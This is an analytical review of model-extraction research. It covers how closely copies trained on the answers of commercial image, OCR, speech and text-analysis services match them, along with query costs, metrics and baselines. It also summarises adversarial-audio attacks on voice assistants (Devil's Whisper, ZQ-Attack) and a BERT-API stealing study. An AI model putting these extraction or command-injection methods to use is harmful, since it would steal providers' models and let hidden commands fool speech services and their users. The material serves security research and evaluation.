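Zhao and colleagues' random baseline for the same filter is surprisingly weak. Its 50.25% accuracy is about what coin tosses would give with two classes and an even mix of images. Yu and colleagues got 76.10% from random images on Clarifai's NSFW filter, but they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Zhao's baseline seems to have started from an untrained network. If so, the 41-point gain combines the effects of pre-training and of choosing queries well, and an extractor could have got much of the pre-training benefit by downloading a public network.

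The traffic-sign result was poor even though the extractor had the unusual advantage of using the target's own training images as queries. The best method tested, MoCo, a relative of SimCLR, reached only 47.21% fidelity. *CloudLeak* did better on the same collection of signs with about half the queries. It reports accuracy instead of fidelity, but the service scored 77.93% and the copy 76.05%, so both must have been correct, and therefore agreed, on at least 53.98% of the test images. The two studies trained separate targets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good starting network can matter more than a sophisticated choice of queries.

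The flower result probably rests on only 170 test images, ten for each of the 17 flower types. Thirteen of the fifteen fidelity figures reported for that target are whole multiples of 1/170, which would be unlikely with a test set of a different size. On 170 images, a fidelity of 50% has a margin of error of about ±7.5 percentage points.

### What more queries buy

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023), a study of facial-emotion and sentiment services by Liang and colleagues, gives the fullest record of how fidelity grows with the query budget. By default, they queried the services with randomly chosen inputs from a public dataset and held back 20% of it for testing. They trained their copies of the facial-emotion models from scratch.

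For Microsoft's emotion model, with faces from RAF-DB, a collection of varied photographs from the internet, fidelity rose as follows:

| Queries | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | about 12,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 68.94% | 73.80% | 77.36% | 79.43% | 81.42% | 83.29% | 84.35% |

The first 256 extra queries added 4.86 points, while the last 4,000 or so added 1.06. From 1,024 queries onwards, each doubling removed about a tenth of the remaining disagreement. Across the whole range, the extractor used 48 times as many queries to cut disagreement from 31% to 16%. A query limit therefore does little to prevent rough copying, but it can make a close copy much harder to make.

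The budget alone doesn't predict the result. With the same collection and about 12,200 queries, the copy of Amazon's model reached only 63.53%. Amazon sorts faces into eight emotions instead of seven, which may explain part of the difference, and its model may also have been trained on very different photographs.

Liang and colleagues tried several ways to get more from each query. Training on unlabelled photographs as well raised fidelity by an average of about one point against Microsoft and six against Amazon. Choosing the most informative photographs gained less than a point at best and often did worse than choosing at random. The size of the copy made little difference, with fidelity varying by less than 0.6 points within one family of networks. Keeping the architecture secret may therefore protect a model less than providers hope.

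Training technique could matter a great deal. On Amazon's sentiment model, the same type of copy, trained on the same answers, reached 42.93% fidelity with stochastic gradient descent, a basic training algorithm, and 81.20% with Lion, a newer one. A poor extraction result may therefore reflect poor training, so it is weak evidence that a service resists copying.

### Whether altered images help

Liang and colleagues also tested the central claim of *CloudLeak*, that altered photographs make better queries. They used two standard alteration methods that Yu and colleagues had also tried. On Amazon with FER+, a collection of small black-and-white faces, altered photographs raised fidelity by more than five points on average. On Amazon with RAF-DB, the results were mixed. On Face++, altered photographs never did better than ordinary ones and sometimes did much worse.

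Even the gain on Amazon is doubtful. With 2,048 queries, fidelity rose from 44.56% with ordinary photographs to 50.29% with altered ones. But elsewhere in the same study, ordinary photographs reached 59.66%, higher than the altered ones, with the same service, photo collection and number of queries.

Altered queries may still help someone who wants to fool the service. Liang and colleagues measured how often the service and the copy agree on adversarial examples. They describe the improvement from altered queries as consistent, but their figures show an improvement in 17 of 24 comparisons, and agreement stayed below 24% throughout.

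Liang and colleagues didn't replicate *CloudLeak* exactly, and the differences are enough to explain some of the conflict. The copies in *CloudLeak* started from trained networks, while Liang and colleagues' face copies started untrained. An untrained copy has no meaningful boundary at first, so a photograph near its boundary may be far from the service's. Liang and colleagues also didn't test FeatureFool, and their settings for the Carlini–Wagner attack push photographs well past the copy's boundary instead of leaving them close to it.

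Zhao and colleagues rebuilt FeatureFool and compared it with other attacks. On Clarifai's NSFW filter, the strongest attack other than their own picked images at random. The later studies suggest that altered images are an optional refinement. Ordinary photographs are enough to make a useful copy, so a provider can't assume that an extractor's queries will look strange.

### Photographs from another source

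A copy may match the service on one collection of photographs and fail on another. Liang and colleagues trained copies on each of four collections and tested them on all four. These are the fidelity figures for Amazon's emotion model:

| Copy trained on | Tested on KDEF | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW | Tested on FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 77.78% | 33.64% | 37.35% | 33.42% |
| RAF-DB | 59.90% | 63.53% | 48.03% | 49.68% |
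| ExpW | 67.36% | 57.38% | 71.09% | 65.85% |
| FER+ | 55.21% | 48.34% | 53.14% | 63.20% |

The KDEF copy has the highest score in the table and also the three lowest. KDEF contains posed pictures of people making exaggerated expressions, which are easy to classify and unlike everyday photographs. The ExpW copy was trained on about 27,000 candid faces and scored well on every dataset. It scored higher on FER+ than the copy trained on FER+ itself, which used only about 3,200 photographs.

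This affects the one-dollar copy of Face++, because Yu and colleagues took their query photographs from KDEF. When Liang and colleagues trained a copy of Face++ on KDEF, its fidelity was 73.61% on other KDEF pictures and 37.67% on RAF-DB. The *CloudLeak* copy may have done better because it started from a trained face network, but its 70.76% accuracy doesn't show how well it would work on ordinary photographs.

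Copies of the sentiment services matched the originals more closely and transferred better to new kinds of text. Copies trained and tested on IMDb film reviews reached 84.30% fidelity to Amazon's service and 86.35% to Microsoft's. For copies trained and tested on Yelp restaurant reviews, the figures were 90.88% and 92.18%. A copy of Microsoft's service trained on film reviews still agreed with it on 90.49% of restaurant reviews. The copy of Amazon's service trained on restaurant reviews fell to 68.05% fidelity on film reviews, perhaps because Amazon has a separate class for mixed opinions and restaurant reviews contain more of them.

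These copies depended heavily on public language models. XLNet, a language model already trained on general text, reached 84.50% fidelity to Amazon on film reviews, while the same network without that training reached 36.39%. The copy learned how to label sentiment from the service's answers, but most of its knowledge of English came from the public model.

### The comparison from 2020 to 2022

Liang and colleagues also trained copies on each year's answers in HAPI, the archive of past answers from commercial services, to see whether the services had become harder to copy. For Microsoft's emotion model, fidelity on FER+ rose by 5.93 points between 2020 and 2021, and on the other two collections it rose by about one point or less. For Amazon's sentiment model, it fell by 2.43 points in the first year and 0.20 in the second, a decline that the researchers don't consider statistically significant.

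They found no clear sign that any provider had added a defence, and suspect most had none. They can't confirm this from the archive, because a change of model can raise or lower fidelity by itself. For example, Microsoft's accuracy on FER+ rose by 3.03 points in the year its model became easier to copy.

Laboratory work supports a link between a classifier's accuracy and how often copies agree with it. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) built three image classifiers and trained 180 copies of each. The copies reproduced the targets' correct answers far more reliably than their mistakes. For the most accurate target, the copy that matched it best agreed with 98.18% of its correct answers and 51.40% of its wrong ones. When a service makes fewer mistakes, there are therefore fewer inputs on which a copy is likely to differ from it.

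Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits a copy's fidelity. This is a strong tendency rather than a strict limit, since one of their copies reached 91.95% fidelity to a target with 91.76% accuracy. A provider that improves its model can therefore also make it easier to copy.

### Accuracy reported as fidelity

Interpreting an extraction result starts with knowing what the percentage measures. *CloudLeak* reports each copy's accuracy, both on its own and as a share of the service's accuracy. For Face++, the copy scored 70.76% and the service 72.10%, a ratio of 98.14%. This doesn't mean the two models agreed on 98% of images, and the study didn't measure agreement, or fidelity, for this copy. The two accuracies allow any fidelity from 42.86%, if the models made their mistakes on different images, to 98.66%.

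Liang and colleagues made this mistake themselves when they cited *CloudLeak* as reporting 81% fidelity and 58% accuracy against Face++. The 81% is relative accuracy (58.10 / 72.10), and both figures are for random photographs.

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, recommends reporting the copy's accuracy and fidelity together, along with the target's own accuracy. It also recommends stating whether the copy started from a trained network. Only 18 of the 47 papers reported this. This matters because, as with the NSFW filter, a trained starting network can account for much of the attack's apparent success.

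### The majority-class baseline

Fidelity can be high when a copy has learned nothing. Suppose a service labels 700 of 1,000 test photographs "neutral". A copy that answers "neutral" every time has 70% fidelity. If m is the share of the service's most common answer and f is the copy's fidelity, then

(f − m) / (1 − m)

shows how far the copy has moved from that baseline towards perfect agreement. With m = 0.70, a fidelity of 80% has covered only a third of the distance. If Clarifai's NSFW answers split evenly on the balanced test images, m = 0.50, and 91.50% has covered 83% of it.

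The moderation result needs this check because random queries gave 73.52% fidelity across five classes after 240 images, while the same approach learned nothing about two NSFW classes from 1,080 images. One possible explanation is that Clarifai's moderation model gave one label to most of the test images. A count of the labels would confirm or rule this out.

In Liang and colleagues' Face++ results, a copy trained on 512 FER+ photographs and a copy trained on 2,048 both had 67.79% fidelity. This could happen if both copies gave every photograph the same label, and Face++ gave that label to 67.79% of the test photographs. A copy that did this would get the same score at any query budget. This explanation is an inference, because the study doesn't report the share of each label.

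Some of the other figures fit the inference. Agreement on adversarial examples was also identical at both budgets, at 14.46%, close to the one in seven expected by chance. The copy trained on all of the roughly 3,200 FER+ queries scored only 64.29%, so the extra data didn't help.

Other results count against the constant-prediction explanation. A copy trained on 1,024 photographs averaged 72.61%, above the supposed constant's 67.79%. Repeated runs at the other two budgets varied slightly, whereas a constant copy would always get the same score on a fixed test set. Two copies trained on altered photographs also share a fidelity, 47.51%, but the two pairs can't both be constant predictions on the same test set, because their two labels would together make up 115% of the answers. The matching scores could also come from an error in the published table. Until someone counts the labels, the 67.79%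 is poor evidence that Face++ is easy to copy.

### Where the test images and the target came from

An extractor usually tests a copy on images from the same source as the queries, which can make the copy look better or worse than it is. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, one set of copies learned from computer-generated pictures. With 1,000 queries, a copy agreed with its target on 95.50% of the generated pictures held back for testing, but on only 67.10% of real test photographs. Copies trained on a collection harder than the target's own did better on the real test set than on their own held-back images. One scored 91.76% on the real test set and 83.48% on its held-back images.

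Photographs of the same people can cause a similar problem. KDEF has 4,900 pictures, 70 of each of 70 people. Liang and colleagues held back a random fifth for testing, so almost everyone in the test set must also have appeared in the training set. This may have made the copy's task easier than it would be with people who weren't in the training set.

Results on targets that researchers train themselves show what a platform's answers reveal to an extractor who already has good images, but not how hard those images are to get. Yu and colleagues trained their Microsoft targets on well-known public collections, so they could find suitable query images easily and knew exactly which classes to expect. Someone copying a manufacturer's private defect detector would first have to find pictures of similar products with similar defects.

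Attacks on a provider's own model avoid this weakness, but Oliynyk and colleagues point out in their review that the model can change during the experiment and that outsiders may be unable to measure how well a copy does on the original task. They recommend testing both on real services and on fixed laboratory models, on which other researchers can repeat the work.

### What high fidelity leaves open

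Even a sound fidelity figure is an average, so copies with the same figure can differ on individual images. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) extracted a laboratory model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, then made thousands of variants of the copy by randomly switching off small parts of it. Fidelity stayed close to 96%, but for 30% to 74% of the X-rays, at least one variant disagreed with the unmodified copy. The percentage depended on the attack and on how much of the copy was switched off.

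That range is less alarming than it sounds, because an X-ray counts as disputed if even one of 5,000 variants gives a different answer, so the share grows as the researchers add variants. No variant disagreed with the original copy on more than 4.35% of the X-rays. Such differences may not matter to a competitor who wants a product that is right most of the time. They matter more to an auditor who wants to know how the service would classify a particular patient, because an equally faithful copy might give the opposite answer.

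## Judging OCR services

An OCR service returns a string of text, usually with the position of each word. A copy can match nearly all of this output and still differ somewhere, whereas a copy of an image classifier, which picks its answer from a fixed list, either matches or doesn't. The positions also make each word a training example. *OCR-IDL* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2022) found an average of 62.5 words a page in a large archive of business documents, so a query about one of those pages yields about sixty examples.

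The classifier definition of fidelity is not very useful for answers this long. A page of 62.5 words has about 375 characters, at six per word, including the space. If a copy agreed with the service on 99% of characters and the disagreements fell at random, the two would return identical text for only 2.3% of pages (0.99³⁷⁵).

### Character error rate

Researchers therefore count the differences within each answer. The character error rate (CER) is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the output into a reference text, divided by the length of the reference:

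CER = (s + i + d) / n

Here s, i and d are the numbers of substitutions, insertions and deletions, and n is the number of characters in the reference. The reference is normally the true text. Using the service's output as the reference instead measures fidelity, with 0% meaning perfect agreement.

Suppose a page reads "INVOICE 1058". The service returns "INVOICE 1O58", with the letter O in place of the zero, and the copy returns the correct text.

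| Comparison | Reference | Output | Differences | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service with the page | INVOICE 1058 | INVOICE 1O58 | 1 of 12 | 8.3% |
| Copy with the page | INVOICE 1058 | INVOICE 1058 | 0 of 12 | 0% |
| Copy with the service | INVOICE 1O58 | INVOICE 1058 | 1 of 12 | 8.3% |

The copy's answer is correct but differs from the service's in 1 of 12 characters, which affects one of the two words. Agreement is therefore 92% by character and 50% by word. An OCR result is hard to interpret without knowing which unit was used.

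Counting changes also works when characters are missing. If the service had returned "INVOICE 058", a comparison position by position would find four mismatches, because everything after the gap has moved, while the CER counts one. CER handles differences in reading order less well. Two models can read every character of a two-column page correctly and still get a high CER against each other if one reads straight across the columns. CER also doesn't measure whether the boxes are in the right place, which needs a separate test.

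As with classifiers, the accuracies of the two models limit their agreement. If the service's CER against the true text is a and the copy's is b, the edit distance between their outputs, divided by the number of true characters, lies between |a − b| and a + b. A service with 2% errors and a copy with 3% therefore differ by 1% to 5%, whether or not one learned from the other. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, although unrelated models can also share common ones, such as confusing O with zero.

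### The nearest experiments to an extraction

No published study appears to have trained a substitute for a commercial OCR service on the service's output and reported how closely the two agree on whole pages. The survey by Zhao and colleagues has categories for attacks on text, vision and graph models, but none for OCR. Oliynyk and colleagues note that attacks have spread to language models, recommender systems and autonomous driving. Nobody seems to have reported a failed attempt on an OCR service either, so the lack of studies doesn't show that these services resist copying.

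The closest work had a different aim. Randika, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Unknown-box Approximation to Improve Optical Character Recognition Performance*, wanted to clean up images so that a given OCR engine would read them better. Training a cleaning network requires knowing how a small change to each pixel affects the engine's errors. A closed engine returns only text, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the engine and worked out the effects from the imitator. Training repeated three steps:

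1. The cleaning network alters an image, and the system adds slight noise to each word.
2. The engine and the imitator both read the word. The imitator adjusts its parameters to match the engine's reading, right or wrong.
3. With the imitator held fixed, the cleaning network adjusts so that the imitator's reading moves towards the true text.

The second step is the same as model extraction except in its purpose. The researchers treated the OCR engines, Tesseract and EasyOCR, as closed, although both are open source. They tested on shop receipts and computer-generated images of single words.

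| Engine | Images | Words correct before | Words correct after | CER before | CER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Receipts | 54.51% | 83.36% | 26.33% | 8.68% |
| Tesseract | Single words | 18.52% | 64.94% | 64.40% | 14.70% |
| EasyOCR | Receipts | 29.69% | 67.97% | 44.27% | 16.46% |
| EasyOCR | Single words | 44.80% | 57.48% | 26.90% | 17.15% |

These figures measure the engine's own accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the imitator matched it. Another test suggests that the imitators learned behaviour specific to each engine. Receipts cleaned for Tesseract raised EasyOCR's word accuracy to 40.44%, compared with 67.97% for receipts cleaned for EasyOCR. If the imitators had learned only what makes print generally legible, the two results should have been closer.

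Randika and colleagues acknowledge that the imitator still couldn't replace the OCR engine, because it could read already cropped words but couldn't locate words on a page.

Tata, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to a live commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, in *Document Image Cleaning using Budget-Aware Black-Box Approximation*. They spent $280 on queries and raised its word accuracy on receipts from 82.57% to 86.69%. The full training schedule would have cost a projected $9,030, so they used 2.5% of its queries.

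To choose those queries, they recorded how badly the imitator had misread each word in the previous round of training and picked words ranging from easy to hard. This requires knowing the true text, so an extractor with unlabelled pages would need another way to choose.

Tesseract's queries are free, which made it possible to measure the effect of larger query budgets. Cleaning raised word accuracy on receipts from 54.51% to 80.73% with 4% of the full query budget, and to 83.36% with all of it, so the small budget gave about nine-tenths of the gain. The 4% excludes an initial pass in which Tesseract read every word once to give the imitator a starting point. Stopping after that pass gave 75.23%.

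In one of their experiments, a cleaning network trained with Tesseract raised Google's accuracy to 88.23%, more than the network trained on Google's own answers. This weakens the case for querying Google at all, because many answers from a free engine can train a better network than a few from the paid service. It doesn't show that Tesseract is the better teacher, since the Tesseract version used 50% of the full budget and the Google version used only 2.5%.

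### Textract's output for 26.6 million pages

Unlike the two cleaning experiments, Biten, Tito and colleagues set out to collect answers on a large scale, and they published the results. They sent 4,614,232 documents, with 26,621,635 pages, to Amazon Textract from a single machine with 16 processor cores. This took about a month, or roughly ten pages a second. They give the cost as $18,000 in one place and value the data at over $20,000 in another.

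The documents came from the Industry Documents Library, a public archive at the University of California, San Francisco, and most date from 1980 to 2010. They include letters, reports, memos and forms, many with smudges and stains. For each page, Textract returned the words and lines, with boxes and outlines around them, and labeled the text as printed or handwritten. Biten and colleagues report totals of 166 million words and 46 million lines, but their per-page and per-document averages both imply ten times as many.

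Research groups had been training document models on the output of different OCR engines, which made the models hard to compare, and university groups often couldn't afford the output that companies used. Publishing the Textract output solved both problems. Although the data wasn't released for copying Textract, it lets anyone train on the stored answers without querying the service, as the HAPI archive does.

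Such data can train a model in two main ways. One is to give the model a page image and train it to predict the text. In *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Donut this way. They used the commercial CLOVA OCR service to transcribe 11 million scanned English pages, then trained Donut to predict each next piece of text from the image and the text before it. Given the image of the invoice and "INVOICE 10", for example, Donut should predict "58".

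Kim's team distilled CLOVA, a commercial OCR service, into Donut. Kim and most of the team worked at NAVER, which owns CLOVA. Their main experiments tested how well Donut classified documents, extracted fields and answered questions, but not how closely its transcriptions matched CLOVA's. Donut is therefore evidence that a model can learn to read from a service's output, but not of how closely the model copies the service.

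The other way uses only the words and their positions. *LaTr* (Biten, Litman and colleagues, 2021) hid short stretches of text and had a language model fill them in. If "1058" is missing from the invoice, the model is given "INVOICE" and an empty box to its right, and has to predict the number. The exact digits can't be inferred, but over millions of pages the model learns what kind of text tends to appear where.

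Several of these researchers worked at Amazon, and they trained their model on Textract's output for about 64 million pages. This raised the model's accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 52.29% to 58.03%. The finished model still relied on an Amazon OCR service to read each photograph, so its owner would have to keep paying for that service.

OCR-IDL has since been used to train an open-weight model, Idefics2. In *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024), adding OCR data raised the score on a document question-answering test from 42.9 to 49.9 after a short training run. The OCR data included OCR-IDL and two other collections, so the result doesn't show how much Textract's answers contributed.

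### Small models taught by general ones

Newer projects can get their training text from general multimodal models instead. For *DharmaOCR* (2026), Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues at the company Dharma-AI collected 39,680 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, and had Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribe them. People checked a sample of the transcriptions. The team then further trained two small open-weight models on these pages. Others had already specialised both models for OCR.

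They compared the resulting models with commercial services on 496 test items in Brazilian Portuguese:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DharmaOCR Full | Open-weight model with further training | 0.925 |
| DharmaOCR Lite | Open-weight model with further training | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General open-weight model | 0.839 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General commercial model | 0.833 |
| olmOCR-2 | Open-weight OCR model | 0.823 |
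| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General commercial model | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.4 | General commercial model | 0.750 |
| GLM-OCR | Open-weight OCR model | 0.710 |
| Google Vision | Commercial OCR service | 0.686 |
| Google Document AI | Commercial OCR service | 0.640 |
| Amazon Textract | Commercial OCR service | 0.618 |
| Mistral OCR 3 | Commercial OCR service | 0.574 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Open-weight OCR model | 0.196 |

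The score is the average of character similarity, which is closely related to CER, and BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words the output shares with the true text. One wrong character spoils a word and every sequence containing it, so Google's score of 0.686 doesn't mean that it misread 31% of the characters. Reading the parts of a page in an unexpected order also lowers the score, which may penalise services that return text line by line.

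Cardoso and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, though 413 of the 496 items came from existing public data sets. The other 83 were legal and administrative documents, which language models transcribed and people then checked in full. The researchers write that they kept the benchmark out of training and model selection. But they describe choosing some training settings partly by "benchmark performance", and they used the benchmark results to choose which two models to name DharmaOCR. Such choices can inflate the winners' scores a little, but they are unlikely to explain a lead of 0.239 over Google Vision.

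In tests by Cardoso and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and olmOCR-2 scored well above all four commercial OCR services, even without fine-tuning. A competitor who wanted to read Brazilian Portuguese documents could have downloaded either model and gotten better results than from a perfect copy of Textract.

### Whether open-weight models remove the motive to copy

For ordinary printed documents in major languages, they remove most of it. *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (Duan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 0.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It scored 94.6 on OmniDocBench, a public test of converting whole pages, compared with 78.83 for Mistral's commercial OCR and 90.33 for Gemini 3 Pro.

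Running such models is cheap. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), in *olmOCR*, put the cost of converting a million pages with the first version of their model at $190, and Cardoso and colleagues put it at about $788 for DharmaOCR Full on a faster chip. An extracted copy would have running costs too, on top of the cost of the queries and training needed to make it. Poznanski and colleagues also released their training data and code, which anyone can adapt.

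Someone who wants to train a new model also doesn't need a commercial service to label the pages. Software can generate pages from known text, so that every label is correct. Kim and colleagues generated two million pages this way in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English. Training on generated pages alone was enough for extracting fields from receipts, but real scans still mattered for answering questions about scanned documents. *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (2026) describes another method, in which separate specialist models find the regions of real web documents, transcribe them and discard doubtful results.

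A commercial service may still have an advantage in language coverage. Google Vision covered 60 major languages in 29 scripts in 2022, according to *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2022), whereas Duan and colleagues' multilingual test covers eight. Portuguese isn't among the eight, and GLM-OCR scored 0.710 on the Brazilian benchmark, well below what its OmniDocBench result might suggest. But Google scored even lower, so supporting a language doesn't guarantee good results in it.

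Reliability is another possible advantage. Open-weight OCR models usually generate text one piece at a time and sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. On the Brazilian benchmark, this happened on 11.69% of pages with GLM-OCR and 21.98% with DeepSeek-OCR. Further training reduced the rate to 0.40% for DharmaOCR Full and 0.20% for Lite. The ABot-OCR team judged that systems with separate detection and recognition steps were still more stable for many structured tasks. A company processing invoices may reasonably prefer a service that makes more ordinary misreadings but never fills a page with repeated text.

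Large hosted models do better than small open ones on handwritten forms. On a test of extracting fields from such forms, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.5 and GLM-OCR scored 86.1. On a more general field-extraction test, the gap was much smaller, at 95.2 to 93.7. Gemini is a general model, though, so these scores are only weak evidence about the older OCR services.

Someone who needs one of these strengths has no reason to copy a whole service. They could start from an open-weight model and, if the provider's contract allows training on transcriptions, buy them only for the languages or documents that the model reads badly. The provider would then see a modest number of queries about unusual pages, instead of the millions that copying the whole service might produce.

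Open-weight models are less useful to someone who wants to fool a particular service, for example by altering an invoice so that the software reads a different amount. That person needs to know which mistakes that service makes. The experiments with Tesseract and EasyOCR suggest that mistakes differ between engines and that an imitator can learn some of them from word images alone.

Custom document models differ from general ones because no public model has been trained on the customer's private examples. A rival may still need little data of its own to rebuild one. Donut, trained on 80 labelled receipts, extracted fields from receipts more accurately than an older model trained on the full set of about 800. Receipts have a fairly predictable layout, though, so a model for long contracts or medical records could be much harder to rebuild from so few examples.

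## Judging speech, translation and text-analysis services

Researchers have copied live translation and sentiment services closely enough to compete with them. The evidence for speech recognition is much weaker. In 2020, one team trained substitutes on the outputs of four commercial recognisers, but only for spoken commands. A later team extracted speech models in more detail, but its targets were public models standing in for a commercial service.

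### Word error rate

Speech researchers compare transcripts by word error rate (WER), which is like the character error rate in OCR but counts substituted, inserted and deleted words instead of characters. If someone says "send the parcels on Tuesday" and the recogniser returns "send the parcel Tuesday", it has made one substitution and one deletion in five words, so the WER is 40%. The WER can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words.

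When WER against the service's transcript is used to measure fidelity, formatting differences count as disagreements. "Meet at 4" and "meet at four" sound identical but differ in one word out of three.

Unrelated recognisers agree closely on clear speech. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists a word error rate of 2.7% for OpenAI's transcription service on clear audiobook recordings, and 1.6% for the best open recogniser it compares. By the same limits that apply to OCR, the two transcripts differ by between 1.1 and 4.3 words for every hundred spoken. Close agreement with a service is better evidence of copying on noisy recordings, where recognisers make more mistakes. Nobody needed to extract OpenAI's model, because the service ran Whisper large-v2, whose weights anyone could download.

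### What transcripts, timings and alternatives teach

A plain transcript is enough to train a recogniser even though it doesn't show which part of the recording produced each word, because common training methods consider every possible way of lining up the words with the sound. *Fast Streaming Transducer ASR Prototyping via Knowledge Distillation with Whisper* (2024) describes recognisers trained only on Whisper's transcripts. The researchers discarded transcripts that consisted of one word repeated three or more times, and they spelled out all the numbers. Without such cleaning, a substitute can also learn the original's glitches and formatting.

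The same project used free software to find the speech in a recording and work out when each word was spoken, so a provider gains little protection by withholding word timings.

A substitute model learns which sounds are ambiguous from alternative transcripts with scores, much as a substitute image classifier learns from a full list of class scores. But *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that speech recognisers typically return no confidence score with a transcription.

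### A rough substitute for four commercial recognisers

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) set out to make audio that people hear as music but a voice assistant obeys as a command. To prepare it, they trained a substitute model for each of four live services, from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. They queried the services with computer-spoken commands, so the substitutes learned a narrow kind of speech.

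About 1,500 queries per service yielded 4.6 hours of training audio. At roughly 25 seconds a query, the team would have submitted more than ten hours, so it presumably discarded over half after checking the services' answers. Estimating from the training data alone would therefore understate how much audio an extractor has to send.

The study reports whether audio that misled a substitute also misled the service, which tests their similarity only on very unusual inputs. It doesn't report the substitutes' fidelity or WER. By the study's measure, a substitute used alone approximated the service poorly. Even after 5,100 queries to Google's command-recognition model, audio prepared on the substitute worked for only one command in four. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on image services in which 800 queries gave a success rate above 90%.

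The substitutes were much more useful when combined with an open-source recogniser unrelated to the services. The table shows how many of ten commands had at least one audio file that worked.

| Service | Open recogniser alone | Open recogniser and substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Google, phone-call model | 10 | 10 |
| Google, command model | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 10 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 1 | 4 |

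The gain came from training on the services' answers, not just from using a second model. When the team replaced the substitute with a similar model that had not learned from Google's answers, only one of four commands worked on Google's command model. Amazon's low score is weak evidence that Transcribe resists the attack, because it also misheard some of the same commands in plain computer speech.

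### Misleading a recogniser without copying it

Four years later, Fang and colleagues attacked speech services without using a substitute. Their method, ZQ-Attack, prepared the audio with four small open recognisers and sent no queries to the target services during preparation. They then tried the audio on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. On every service, at least one file worked for each of the ten commands. The study counts this as a 100% success rate, which doesn't mean that every file worked.

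Someone who wants to fool a speech service may therefore no longer need to extract its model, in which case the provider would see no large batch of training queries before the attack. Attacking a service by querying it directly has also become more efficient. Cheng and colleagues reached a success rate of about 96% on four commercial services with an average of 35 queries per audio file, without training a substitute model on the services' answers. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) again prepares audio on a public recogniser without querying the target, but the audio is meant to cause transcription errors in general, not to produce a chosen command.

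None of this gives a competitor a copy of the service. A competitor who wants to sell transcription still needs a good recogniser, but open models make few errors on clear speech, so extraction is a less attractive way to get one.

### When the service returns numbers

Some speech models turn each short slice of a recording into a long list of numbers, called a representation, rather than into text. Smaller models can use these representations as input to spot keywords or judge a speaker's emotion, so a copy of the speech model would be useful for many tasks.

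Hsu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models*, expected companies to start selling representations of speech, as some already did for text. They tested extraction on two public models, HuBERT Base and WavLM Base+. Their substitute had two transformer layers, compared with twelve in each target. It first learned from 960 hours of audiobooks without any queries, and then learned to reproduce the target's representations. For each slice of audio, training minimised

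−ln σ(cos(h, ĥ)) + (1/D) Σ |h_j − ĥ_j|

where h is the target's list of D numbers and ĥ is the substitute's. The cosine is highest when the two lists point in the same direction, and σ is the curve used in logistic regression. The second term is the average difference between matching numbers. Every slice of audio thus gives the substitute hundreds of numerical targets, far more than the few words in a transcript.

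The researchers tested the substitute by training small models on its representations and measuring those models' performance on four tasks. The table gives the best result at each query budget for the WavLM target. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows the error rate in working out who spoke when, for which lower is better.

| Task | No queries | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | Unlimited | Target |
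|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting keywords | 92.41% | 93.67% | 94.68% | 95.46% | 96.33% | 97.37% |
| Identifying the speaker's request | 77.91% | 82.92% | 90.40% | 92.33% | 95.68% | 99.00% |
| Recognising emotion | 57.70% | 59.87% | 62.29% | 63.71% | 64.02% | 68.65% |
| Who spoke when (error) | 7.86% | 8.74% | 7.31% | 6.84% | 6.72% | 3.50% |

Ten hours of queries gave the substitute about four-fifths of the improvement in identifying requests that unlimited queries gave. The substitute was much worse at telling speakers apart, and it did worse after six minutes of queries than with none. Its smaller size probably explains some of the remaining gap.

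The researchers also assumed that a service would return representations from every layer, and they trained on three of them. A company that returned only the last layer would reveal less.

### Nonsense as training data

Text-analysis models are easier to copy when the target and the copy start from the same public language model. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that the queries then don't have to make sense. They trained both their own targets and the copies from BERT, a language model that Google had released, and did not use a commercial service.

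For sentiment analysis, the researchers strung together random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary. One query began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program", and the target rated it negative with 76.54% confidence. Other tasks needed queries with some structure. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, they made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. For questions about a passage, they drew words from the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark.

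They also tried real sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia, but the questions about them were still nonsense. The table gives each copy's accuracy, then its fidelity.

| Task | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
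| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
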